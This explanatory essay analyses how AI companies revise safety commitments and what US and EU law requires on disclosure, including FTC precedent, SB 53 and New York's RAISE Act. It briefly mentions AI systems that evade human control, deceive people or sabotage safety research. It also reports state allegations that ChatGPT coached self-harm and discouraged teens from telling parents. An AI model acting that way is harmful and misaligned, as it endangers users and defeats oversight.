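Anthropic's version 3.0 shows why a change and its announcement should be judged separately. Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for saying in advance that it would not keep its old commitments, but still accuses it of breaking promises people had relied on. Announcing the end of the pause commitment mostly met the duty to prevent loss. The announcement came while Karnofsky still thought that catastrophic risk from existing systems was not high, so outsiders had some time to respond before the old promise would have mattered most. It did less for people who had already taken jobs because of that promise, since they couldn't get back the offers they had turned down.

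Under the duty of fidelity, Anthropic still had to justify the change, and it argued that pausing alone would not make the world safer. One can accept this and still think the company owed people something. Someone who misses a friend's wedding to take their child to hospital has done the right thing but should still apologise. Similarly, Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants people to hold the company accountable for breaking its promise.

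Much of the anger was about the years before the revision, when Anthropic let people think its commitment was firmer than it was. GovAI writes that the company failed to correct that impression, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for it. A clear announcement in 2026 could stop people from relying on the promise, but it couldn't undo what they had already done because of it.

A company could also have an excellent reason to drop a rule and still wrong people by not telling them. OpenAI's old ban prohibited projects to protect hospitals from hackers, and few people would object to a narrower rule. But someone who had assured colleagues that OpenAI turned away all military customers would still have needed to know that this was no longer true.

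### Does criticism teach companies to keep quiet?

The criticism of Anthropic may encourage other companies to revise their commitments quietly, or to promise nothing in the first place. Few people seem to have noticed in 2024 when Anthropic quietly loosened its commitment to pause, but critics accused it of betrayal when it openly dropped the rest in 2026. One reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter complained that people were punishing Anthropic for breaking its safety promises more than they punished OpenAI for not taking safety seriously at all.

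A company may do better to weaken a commitment quietly if outsiders rarely catch such changes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the company would lose 10 points of goodwill by announcing the change and 20 if it were caught making the change quietly. If outsiders catch one quiet change in four, the company loses 5 points on average by keeping quiet, so it does better to say nothing. If they catch three in four, it loses 15 on average, so it does better to announce the change.

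Critics could therefore encourage companies to announce their changes by going easier on those that do, but if they stopped criticising them altogether, commitments would become worthless. Karnofsky wants people to judge a revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. Mowshowitz replies that people's anger at broken commitments was what enforced them. The better course is to catch quiet revisions more often and criticise them more harshly than open ones. By that standard, Anthropic deserved harsher criticism for its 2024 revision than for its 2026 one.

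Promising less isn't always a loss. A promise that a company won't keep gives people false information, and Anthropic at least doesn't present its roadmap of public goals as binding. But companies that promise less put less pressure on themselves and their rivals. Karnofsky thinks it is much easier for governments to require what companies already do, and Mowshowitz points out that this is a reason for companies to commit to more. Habryka asks that companies at least be consistent. When Thomas described Anthropic as "committed" to new kinds of risk reporting, Habryka suggested "intending" instead.

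## Can a quiet revision be illegal?

No general law in the United States requires a company to announce every change to its published policies. Some newer laws regulate how developers publish their safety frameworks, but OpenAI's usage policy and Google's AI principles aren't safety frameworks. Anyone challenging the edits to those two documents would have to rely on older, broader laws on consumer protection, misrepresentation, contracts or securities.

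That law is in one respect easier to satisfy than the stricter philosophical definitions of deception, because most legal claims don't require proof that a company wanted readers to go on believing the old text. Nobody has shown that OpenAI or Google wanted this. But most of the claims are open only to people who bought something, signed something or lost money, and few people who cared about these commitments seem to have done any of those things because of them.

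| Claim | Who can bring it | What they must prove | Must they prove intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive practice | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC); states under similar laws | A statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices | No |
| Unfair practice | The FTC; many states | Substantial harm that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs | No |
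| Failure to disclose | Usually the other party to a business deal | A duty to disclose, a lack of reasonable care, and financial loss from relying on the silence | Not on Oregon's reading |
| Breach of contract | A party to the contract | A binding term and a breach of it, plus a loss to recover more than token damages | No |
| Promissory estoppel | Someone who relied on a promise | A promise, foreseeable reliance, and injustice unless a court enforces it | No |
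| Securities fraud | Investors who traded; the securities regulator | A false statement or half-truth about an important fact; investors must also prove reliance and loss | Yes, or recklessness |
| Misleading registration statement | Investors who bought the registered shares | A false statement, a half-truth, or the omission of a required fact | No |

### The FTC's test for deception

The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In a letter to Congress that remains the standard account of its approach, the FTC (1983) gave deception three elements:

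1. A representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers.
2. Consumers who take it that way are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their choices or conduct regarding a product.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the practice actually misled anyone. It is enough that a significant minority of reasonable consumers would misunderstand it. The FTC won't act on every misunderstanding, though. The letter quotes an old ruling that a baker may sell "Danish pastry" made in America even if a few people think it comes from Denmark.

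An omission is deceptive only if something the company said or did creates a false expectation without the missing fact. It isn't enough that the fact would have been helpful. OpenAI's changelog entry is therefore a better basis for a deception claim than its silence or Google's announcement of a new focus. The FTC judges the overall impression, not the literal truth of each sentence, so it wouldn't matter that the new rules really were "clearer" in some ways.

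Both companies could point out that they had warned readers their texts might change. That probably wouldn't be enough, because the FTC says pro forma disclaimers may not cure a misleading message. A lack of evidence that readers were misled would be a better defence. The FTC once dismissed a complaint against sellers of unmarked craft goods in Alaska because its own lawyers hadn't shown that buyers assumed the goods were handmade by Native Alaskans. It might likewise want a survey or testimony showing that readers took "clearer" to mean the military ban was still there.

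Materiality is the hardest element to prove. The term has a narrower meaning here than in Zhu's study, where any change of substance counts as material. The FTC presumes that a claim is material if it is express or significantly involves safety. But its safety cases are about products that might hurt the buyer, such as tyres, and an army's use of ChatGPT doesn't make it more dangerous to a student. If the FTC couldn't rely on a presumption, it would need evidence that customers cared about the pledge, for instance that they had paid more because of it.

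The customers' reasons wouldn't have to be financial or even sensible. The FTC takes consumers' preferences as given, and it quotes a legal commentary on the "many more-or-less sentimental considerations" that ordinary people regard as important. If enough subscribers had chosen ChatGPT over a rival because OpenAI banned military use, the company couldn't defend itself by arguing that the ban made no difference to the service they received.

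### A privacy policy changed without notice

The closest precedent involves Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading lessons. In its privacy policy in 2001, the company promised not to "sell, rent or loan" customers' personal information without their explicit consent, and never to give anyone information about children under 13. It also promised to notify customers on its website or by email if its practices changed materially.

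According to the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp* (2004), Gateway began renting out customers' names, addresses, phone numbers and purchase histories in April 2003, along with their children's sex and age range. On 20 June it posted a new policy that let it give names, addresses and phone numbers to "reputable companies" unless customers wrote in to object. It did nothing else to alert them. By the time it suspended the rentals on 1 July, it had earned about $4,608 from them.

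The FTC brought three charges, and the AI cases match them only in part:

| Charge against Gateway | Closest counterpart among the AI companies |
|---|---|
| It rented out information after promising not to (deceptive) | OpenAI was already working with DARPA when it lifted its military ban |
| It applied the new policy to information collected under the old one (unfair) | None that is obvious |
| It promised notice of material changes and gave none (deceptive) | Anthropic's framework commits the company to recording changes in a changelog |

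The DARPA comparison is weak because OpenAI's ban was a rule for customers, and it was unclear whether the rule covered that project. The unfairness charge against Gateway is even harder to apply to OpenAI, because Gateway's customers had already handed over their information and couldn't take it back, whereas someone who disliked OpenAI's edit could stop using ChatGPT. The closest equivalent might be a user who let OpenAI train its models on their conversations only because it barred military customers. That user couldn't withdraw what the models had learned, but would have trouble proving that motive or any substantial injury.

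The charge about notice is the most relevant, and it depended on Gateway's own promise to give notice. The FTC objected that Gateway had posted the new policy without indicating that it had materially changed or "what aspects of the policy had changed". OpenAI and Google announced that they had updated their texts but didn't tell readers that they had removed the bans, so both notices would probably fall short of that standard. However, a company that only warns that its policy may change has not promised to tell people when it does. Anthropic made something closer to such a promise, and its account of version 3.0 left out some of the changes. The FTC would still have to show that those changes mattered to customers.

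Gateway revised its policy again on 17 July 2003 and added "(updated July 17, 2003)" to the link. The revised paragraph on children omitted the promise about sharing their information. The FTC quoted both the label and the paragraph but didn't say whether a date would have been adequate notice.

The case settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's theory, and Gateway admitted nothing. Gateway gave up the $4,608 and agreed not to share the old information without customers' express consent. Howard Beales, the FTC's head of consumer protection, summed up the principle in the agency's press release: "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played." Gotshall (2004), in *Website Privacy Policies*, concluded that a clause reserving the right to change a policy doesn't let a company apply the changes to data it already holds. On that principle, Google could stop promising not to build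 weapons in future, but it still couldn't mislead people about what it had done.

### Does the 2024 warning still stand?

In February 2024, a month after OpenAI's edit, FTC staff published a warning to AI companies about personal data, *Quietly Changing Your Terms of Service Could Be Unfair or Deceptive*. They wrote that it may be unfair or deceptive for a company to start sharing customers' data, or training AI on it, and to tell them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms or privacy policy. They cited Gateway and a more recent complaint against a genetic testing company that had expanded the kinds of third parties with which it could share customers' data. OpenAI's military ban and Google's weapons pledge did not concern personal data.

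The FTC's technology blog still listed the warning about quiet changes in May 2026, though the agency had removed other posts after the change of administration. In 2025 it took down at least three posts on AI that staff had written under its previous chair, Lina Khan, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI*. Common Dreams reported that it had also removed four years of business guidance, and that one deleted article's address led to an error message.

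Removing the FTC staff's blog post wouldn't have made much legal difference, because a staff post can't create or repeal a duty and the statute the FTC used against Gateway is still in force. The post is better evidence of which cases the agency wants to bring than of what the law requires.

### The duty to correct an earlier statement

A person who has lost money can sometimes sue for misrepresentation without waiting for the FTC. *Doing Things With Half-Truths* (Azmat, 2025) explains that contract and tort law impose no freestanding duty to disclose, but someone who chooses to share information must add whatever is needed to stop it from misleading.

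Section 551 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law that courts may follow or reject, describes when silence can make someone liable. A party to a business transaction must take reasonable care to disclose facts needed to keep a partial statement from misleading the other party, and new information that makes an earlier statement untrue or misleading. The second duty closely fits a quiet revision. For example, OpenAI's statement that it barred military use was true until OpenAI changed the rule.

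The Oregon Supreme Court explained where the section came from in *United States Nat. Bank of Oregon v. Fought* (1981). In that case, accountants had kept quiet while a client diverted money that it had agreed to pay into an account controlled by its bank. The drafters of the original Restatement had relied mainly on an English judge, Lord Blackburn, whom they quoted as saying that someone who makes a true statement "is bound to communicate any change of condition which falsifies it". The Oregon judges looked up the 1880 case and couldn't find those words in it. They also explained that the section imposes liability for a failure to take reasonable care, so the defendant's intent is irrelevant.

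Suppose that in early January 2024 a Quaker school was negotiating a three-year contract for ChatGPT and told OpenAI's salesperson that it had chosen the company because of its ban on military use. OpenAI lifted the ban on 10 January, the salesperson didn't mention the change, and the school signed on 15 January. If the school then had to pay to switch suppliers, it would have a good claim under section 551, which OpenAI might have avoided by disclosing the change in a one-sentence email before the school signed.

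No such customer has come forward, and most readers were in a much weaker position. They weren't negotiating with OpenAI or Google, and section 551 mainly protects people who are. But in 1967 a federal judge in New York let a case proceed against accountants who had learned that their published figures for a client were wrong and hadn't said so for a year. He thought the duty to correct could extend beyond the immediate parties to a transaction, but he did not announce a rule. The investors in that case had also relied on the figures to make financial decisions, and most readers of a usage policy couldn't claim that.

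The law also varies by state. According to *Fraud by Non-Disclosure*, a chapter in a legal reference work, a duty to speak arises when new information makes an earlier disclosure untrue. But the Texas Supreme Court has neither adopted nor rejected section 551, according to JD Supra, and a Texas appeals court held that any such duty arises before the parties complete their transaction. On that view, a company wouldn't have to tell existing customers about a later edit unless it was selling them something new.

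### Changed terms and unkept promises

Contract law gives a clearer answer to the defence that the new text was on the website for anyone to read. Joe Douglas had bought long-distance telephone service from America Online, which sold the business to Talk America. Talk America then posted a revised contract on its website that added charges, banned class actions and required disputes to go to arbitration (Kim, 2007, *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Contract Amendments Unilaterally Posted to Website*). Douglas had no reason to visit the site because his credit card was billed automatically. When he discovered the charges and sued, Talk America tried to make him arbitrate under the new terms.

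The federal appeals court for the western states refused. It reasoned that a revised contract is only an offer, and that Douglas couldn't have accepted an offer he didn't know about. It said customers have "no obligation to check the terms on a periodic basis". Otherwise they would have to visit the site every day and "compare every word" of the posted contract with their own. Readers of AI policies face the same comparison when a company's notice doesn't identify what changed.

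The court didn't say what kind of notice would be adequate (FindLaw, 2007). Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Contract Amendment Without Notice*, finds the opinion vague on whether a customer could agree at the start to accept later changes without notice. Many companies write such a clause into their terms.

More importantly, the remedy doesn't help people who want a deleted ban restored. Douglas won the right to keep his old terms, but no OpenAI customer would sue to keep itself banned from military work. The ban also didn't clearly give any customer the right to make OpenAI refuse other customers. Google's pledge wasn't obviously part of a contract with anyone.

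Douglas's argument is more useful against new restrictions. In October 2026 OpenAI widened its rule against automating high-stakes decisions without human review to cover other actions, such as transactions. A start-up that broke only the new part of the rule could argue that it had never agreed to that part. OpenAI would have a better answer than Talk America did, because it gave thirty days' notice that a new policy was coming and kept the old one online.

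Someone without a contract may be able to rely on promissory estoppel. Under section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a court can enforce a promise if the person who made it should have expected others to act on it, somebody did, and only enforcement would avoid injustice. An engineer might, for example, have turned down another job in 2024 because Google had pledged not to build weapons. Google could have foreseen such reliance, since it made the pledge to calm a staff revolt. But it had also warned that its list of excluded uses might change, so a court might treat the pledge as a statement of current policy rather than a promise. Even if the engineer won, the court would be more likely to award money for the lost job than to bar Google from building weapons.

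Anthropic's recruits might have a better case, because the company had written "we commit to pause" and an employee has acknowledged that the policy played some role in hiring. But their complaint would be that Anthropic abandoned its promise, whether or not it announced the change. Notice would mainly affect how long recruits could reasonably rely on the old text, because they could no longer do so once they heard about the change.

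### Half-truths told to investors

In securities law, the difference between saying nothing and saying something misleading can decide a case. Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored fuel oil with a sulphur content of about 3%. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a 0.5% limit on sulphur in ships' fuel, starting in 2020, but Macquarie didn't discuss the limit in its offering documents. When Macquarie announced in 2018 that customers were renting less storage, its share price fell by about 41%. An investor, Moab Partners, sued under Rule 10b-5(b), which prohibits both false statements and omissions that make a company's other statements misleading.

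In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that SEC Rule 10b-5(b) doesn't cover "pure omissions", even when another regulation requires the company to disclose the fact. Investors must identify a statement that the omission made misleading. The justices compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

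By that comparison, xAI made a pure omission when it revised its framework without publishing any account of the changes. OpenAI's announcement of "clearer" rules is closer to a half-truth, like telling one's parents about dessert. A judge might not agree, because the Court expressly declined to decide what makes a statement misleading as a half-truth. Azmat criticises securities law for identifying half-truths mechanically and prefers the common law's more flexible approach.

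A company that follows this reasoning might conclude that publishing no changelog is safer than publishing an incomplete one. However, *On the disclosure of half-truths and the duty to update*, a journal article on the economics of disclosure, concludes that managers reveal a wider range of private information when the law defines half-truths broadly. A broad definition might therefore lead to fuller changelogs, though safety promises differ from private financial information.

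The law is also unsettled on whether a company must tell investors when a true statement becomes false. Mendelsohn and Brush (2015), two lawyers in private practice, distinguish a duty to correct statements that were false when made from a duty to update ones that later events made false. Courts are generally more receptive to the duty to correct. A revised pledge falls under the duty to update, since Google presumably meant what it said in 2018. Investors therefore have less legal support for their claim than the Quaker school would have under section 551, which covers both kinds of statement.

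Investors in Google's parent company would also have to show that the weapons pledge mattered to the value of the shares and that they lost money when the pledge's deletion became known, which would be difficult. Reporters revealed it on the day of Google's announcement, which left little time for anyone to trade in the false belief that the pledge still stood. Dropping the pledge also gave Google access to new business, which many shareholders would welcome.

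When a company first sells shares to the public, it must file a registration statement describing its business and risks. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes the company liable if that document is false or misleading. Unlike Rule 10b-5(b), section 11 also covers simply leaving out a required fact, and buyers don't have to prove intent. Section 11 now matters for Anthropic. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reported that the agency's demand arrived on the day the company pitched its initial public offering.

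Suppose a lab tells investors in its registration statement that its safety framework requires it to delay dangerous models. If the duty applies only while the lab believes it is ahead of its competitors, leaving out that condition could make the claim a half-truth. Investors would still have to show that the condition was important to them. It might well be, because the lab would lose revenue if it had to stop selling its best model, and continuing to sell it could lead to more lawsuits.

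### Who bought anything because of the pledge?

The people with the most reason to object to a deleted ban often have the weakest legal claims. Larkfield's tenants' association, for instance, had never bought anything from the company. It could complain to the FTC or a state attorney general, but either one would have to explain how the edit had misled consumers about a product.

OpenAI and Google would have similar defences:

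| Obstacle | OpenAI's military ban | Google's weapons and surveillance pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Were the people misled consumers? | Some were; the changelog was for people who used OpenAI's products | Many used Google's products, but Google made the pledge to its staff and the public |
| Did the commitment affect a purchase? | Possibly for customers who objected to military work, but none is publicly known | Harder to show, since people seldom choose a search engine for its weapons policy |
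| What did they lose? | At most a subscription fee or the cost of switching | For customers, very little; for employees, perhaps another job |
| Was the text too vague? | Not for warfare; less clear for office work or defensive projects | Not for weapons; the "internationally accepted norms" on surveillance are vaguer |
| Was it open to revision? | Yes, the policies "may change" | Yes, the list "may evolve" |

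In both cases, vagueness is the smallest of these obstacles. The FTC generally ignores obvious exaggeration, which would probably protect Google's later description of its principles as "north star standards". Google's earlier pledge that "We will not design or deploy AI" for weapons is not that kind of exaggeration. The right to revise is a better defence against a claim that the company broke its promise than against a claim that it misdescribed the revision.

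The lack of financial loss is a bigger obstacle in a private lawsuit than in a government one. A private claimant generally has to show that the edit caused them a loss. The FTC treats injury and materiality as the same thing, so it has to show only that consumers were likely to have chosen differently. If anyone could win a case over OpenAI's 2024 changelog entry, it would probably be the FTC or a state, with evidence from customers who had cared about the ban. I expect even that case would be difficult. Google's edit would be harder to challenge, because the pledge was less closely connected to anything consumers bought.

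### The federal and state actions of 2026

Regulators are paying more attention to what AI companies tell the public, but so far they have focused on subjects other than quiet revisions. In early October 2026 an FTC spokesperson confirmed an investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). On 14 October the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are formal orders to produce evidence. Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) first reported the demands, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* also covered them.

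Each demand is more than 50 pages long, a person familiar with the investigation told Axios. The FTC wants marketing materials, details of privacy policies, and documents on security incidents and safeguards. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. None of these reports mentions revised usage policies, AI principles or safety frameworks. The marketing materials could include claims about safety commitments, which investigators could compare with later versions of those commitments. But a demand for documents is not an accusation, and the FTC may never take up the subject.

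On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia went further and sued OpenAI separately in their own states' courts. Associated Press's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of violating state consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona alleges that the chatbot encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents.

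OpenAI answered that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. Its spokesperson mentioned parental controls and break reminders, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Florida's attorney general had filed a similar case in June.

The eight states allege that OpenAI misled consumers about how safe ChatGPT was and didn't adequately disclose risks it knew about. Neither news agency reports that they complained about a revised commitment. To prove their case, the states would need evidence of what OpenAI said and what it knew at the time, but not an old version of any policy.

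The suits could still affect later cases about revisions. If a court accepts that a company's general statements about safety influence people's decision to use a chatbot, a state could more easily argue that a safety commitment did too. Xinhua reports that some of the states also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. That restriction would be close to what a safety framework covers, and would go well beyond the refunds and corrected advertisements that consumer cases usually produce.

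## What must developers publish when they revise a safety framework?

Since 1 January 2026, a California law has required the largest AI developers to explain material revisions of their safety frameworks within thirty days. To enforce it, the state doesn't have to prove that anybody bought a product because of the old text, which is the hardest thing to prove in most deception claims. The European Union also asks for a changelog, and New York's version of the California law takes effect on 1 January 2027. But these rules are about safety frameworks, so a company that deletes a line from its usage policy or AI principles has to publish little more than it did before.

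### California's thirty-day rule

The California law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53. Its rules on frameworks apply to companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue of more than $500 million. Their frameworks must address catastrophic risks. According to Fortune (2026), these include AI that helps create biological weapons, carries out serious cyberattacks by itself or evades human control.

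California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to publish a framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If the developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the new framework and "a justification for that modification" within thirty days.

The thirty days for publishing start when the framework changes, so a developer can work under its new rules for a month before the public sees them. An employee who relied on a promise in the old framework might not learn that it was gone until after the company had released a model that the old framework would not have allowed. OpenAI treated its customers better in October 2026, when it gave them thirty days' notice before a new usage policy took effect.

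The duty to comply also gives companies a new reason to revise their frameworks. Anthropic once finished a round of evaluations three days late, disclosed the delay and lengthened the interval between evaluations. Under SB 53, a late evaluation could expose a large developer to a penalty, so a developer that expects to miss a deadline has an incentive to change it first. The law allows this as long as the company publishes its reasons.

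SB 53 does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out. It is also unclear whether "that modification" means a revision as a whole or each material change within it. Suppose Larkfield, an imaginary company large enough for the law to apply, rewrites its framework. It drops a promise of outside testing and raises the threshold at which it would hold back a model, then publishes a post that explains only the threshold change. That post may be justification enough if the modification is the whole rewrite, but if each change counts, Larkfield has broken the law by not justifying its decision to drop the testing promise.

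Zhu reads the statute as applying to the framework as a whole and concludes that a company can comply by explaining a revision in general terms. The stricter reading is also defensible, since it is hard to justify a change without mentioning it. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

SB 53 also prohibits developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, and prohibits large developers from making one about whether they are following their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both reasonable and made in good faith. Google DeepMind called its thresholds "sharpened" in September 2025, before the law took effect. A company that used that word today for a threshold it knew to be looser could be violating the law. An editor's honest and understandable mistake would probably be exempt.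 A company that publishes nothing about a revision makes no statement, so only the duty to justify the change would apply.

The state attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million while amending the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty would deter more if each unexplained change were a separate violation, which again depends on what "that modification" means.

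### Europe's changelog

The European rules are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter is for developers of the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Commission's power to enforce the underlying rules began on 2 August 2026 for new models and begins in 2027 for models that were already on the market, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

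A developer that signs the Code must include a changelog with "any update" of its framework, describing how and why the text changed, with a version number and a date. Unlike California's rule, this requirement applies even if the change isn't material. It would make it hard for a signatory to do what Meta did in March 2025, when it narrowed its framework's scope and kept the old version number. But the Code doesn't specify how detailed the changelog must be. A developer that ended outside testing could write "We revised our testing procedures in the light of experience", which arguably describes how and why the framework changed but doesn't tell readers that outside testing has ended.

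Signatories must also assess their frameworks every twelve months, or sooner if something, such as a serious incident, gives them reason to think that a framework has become inadequate or that they aren't following it. Each assessment must record any failures to follow the framework and the reasons for them. That would preserve evidence of a breach even if the company later rewrote the rule it had broken.

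The public may see little of this. A signatory must give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to a framework or update within five business days of confirming it, and EU confidentiality rules protect what the office receives. Neither this measure nor the one on changelogs requires the company to publish anything. The Code separately provides for public summaries in some circumstances, but a summary can easily omit a change that the full changelog includes. Zhu points out that the AI Office already receives what it would need to calculate a silent revision rate for every signatory.

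California relies more on the public, though developers can redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

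### New York from January 2027

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. She had complained that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports, and the amendment brought the act into line with California's law. It adopted the same $500 million threshold and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their previous level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

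New York's revision duty is the same as California's, at least according to *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, which Cybersecurity Law Report published before the amendment passed. New York may get clearer rules, however, because the act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make them. The department could presumably define "material modification", which California's legislature didn't do.

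| | California, SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers of the most advanced models that sign | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| What triggers it | A material modification | Any update | A material modification |
| What the developer must produce | The new framework and a justification | A changelog of how and why, a version number and a date | The new framework and a justification |
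| Deadline | 30 days | Five business days to give the AI Office access | 30 days |
| Who sees the new text | The public, except for redacted passages | The AI Office in full; the public perhaps in summary | The public, probably with redactions |
| Possible consequence | Up to $1 million per violation | Requests for information, access to models or recalls, under the AI Act | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

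Illinois has enacted a frontier AI law as well, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports.

### Why the two best-known edits would fall outside

OpenAI removed its military-use ban and Google dropped its weapons pledge before any of these rules applied. The rules on revisions probably wouldn't have required either company to explain the change. Google revised its safety framework on the same day that it removed the pledge from its AI principles. If SB 53 had been in force, Google would have had to justify any material change to the framework, but not the removal of the pledge.

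SB 53 covers usage rules in one way: a developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a transparency report that includes any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on the model's use. This requirement also applies to smaller frontier developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). But the report only has to list the restrictions that exist at the time. If OpenAI had deleted its military-use ban under this law, it would not have had to publish anything until it released its next frontier model. The report for that model would have listed the remaining rules, and readers would have had to compare it with the previous report to see that the ban was missing.

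The prohibition on misleading statements could apply to a few edits of usage policies. If a company stopped banning customers from developing biological weapons and called the edit a clarification, it might be making a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. An edit that let a navy clerk use the model to tidy up a purchase order would not involve catastrophic risk.

A company can also move a commitment out of its framework. The move itself would probably count as a material modification, but the company could then edit the commitment in its new location without explaining the changes. Zhu found eight commitments that companies had moved to another document or to a section of non-binding recommendations. The companies had not clearly announced six of these moves.

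It isn't always obvious which of a developer's documents is the legal framework. Anthropic's best-known safety framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, but it wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet legal requirements. If SB 53 applies only to the Frontier Compliance Framework, the law doesn't require Anthropic to justify changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, although Anthropic usually explains them. OpenAI also has two documents, its Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework it published in May 2026.

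The level of detail also matters, because a vague framework seldom needs revising. A company that promises only "appropriate testing" can replace every test it runs without changing the framework's text. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, treats the level of detail required as one of the choices California faces.

### Anthropic's compliance framework

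Anthropic's current Frontier Compliance Framework, dated 24 July 2026, promises a changelog with justifications within thirty days of any material update. SB 53 requires the justifications but not the changelog.

Anthropic reports in its changelog entry for 8 June 2026, which Zhu reproduces, that it revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The entry gives this brief reason but does not show whether a model would now cross the threshold earlier or later than before. Readers could not find out by comparing versions, because the earlier ones were no longer available when Zhu looked for them.

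SB 53's section on frameworks does not expressly require developers to keep old versions online. A developer must keep redacted passages for five years, but the section has no similar rule for published text that the developer later replaces. Anthropic keeps earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy online, so it could easily do the same for the framework that SB 53 requires.

### Did the California law make revisions clearer?

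There is no sign of it yet. Zhu divided the eight revisions that came with a company account into those completed before SB 53 took effect and those completed afterwards. The strict silent revision rate, which counts vague mentions as omissions, was 60% before and 67% after. The first row below is Zhu's comparison, and the others regroup the same study's counts:

| Revisions compared | Before 1 January 2026 | After |
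|---|---|---|
| All eight with an account | 92 of 153 changes (60%) | 160 of 239 (67%) |
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind only | 68 of 111 (61%) | 71 of 113 (63%) |
| All eight, plus xAI's four counted as silent | 136 of 197 (69%) | 204 of 283 (72%) |

The increase could easily be due to which companies happened to revise their frameworks. Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only in the later group, and OpenAI only in the earlier one. Of the two companies in both groups, Anthropic's rate rose from 56% to 67% while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. Zhu acknowledges that three revisions before the law and five after it are too few to show that it had any effect.

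Even full compliance might not have lowered the rate. If SB 53 allows a company to give only general reasons for a revision, the company can comply without listing most of the individual changes. Zhu therefore proposes requiring developers to list every material change.

Microsoft appears to have lowered its own standard to the legal minimum, perhaps because of the new rules. In February 2026, it switched from six-monthly to yearly discussions of its framework, and explained in its changelog that this aligned the schedule "with regulatory obligations". Both SB 53 and the EU Code require a review at least once a year, but neither prevents a company from holding one more often.

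### Has anyone enforced these duties?

No regulator appears to have taken public action over a revised safety framework. The first public accusation under SB 53 was that a developer had not followed its existing framework. In February 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and The Midas Project said that OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied.

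OpenAI also said that The Midas Project had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". According to Fortune, OpenAI had tried to clarify the wording in a safety report. If OpenAI had always intended the narrower rule, the report changed nothing. If the report narrowed the rule, OpenAI changed what its framework required without editing it, and people who read only the framework wouldn't know. The more ambiguous the original text, the harder it is to tell which happened.

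California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since acted against OpenAI for a different reason. In August 2026 he announced an investigation into a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. He subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, when his office said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws (California Attorney General's office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026).

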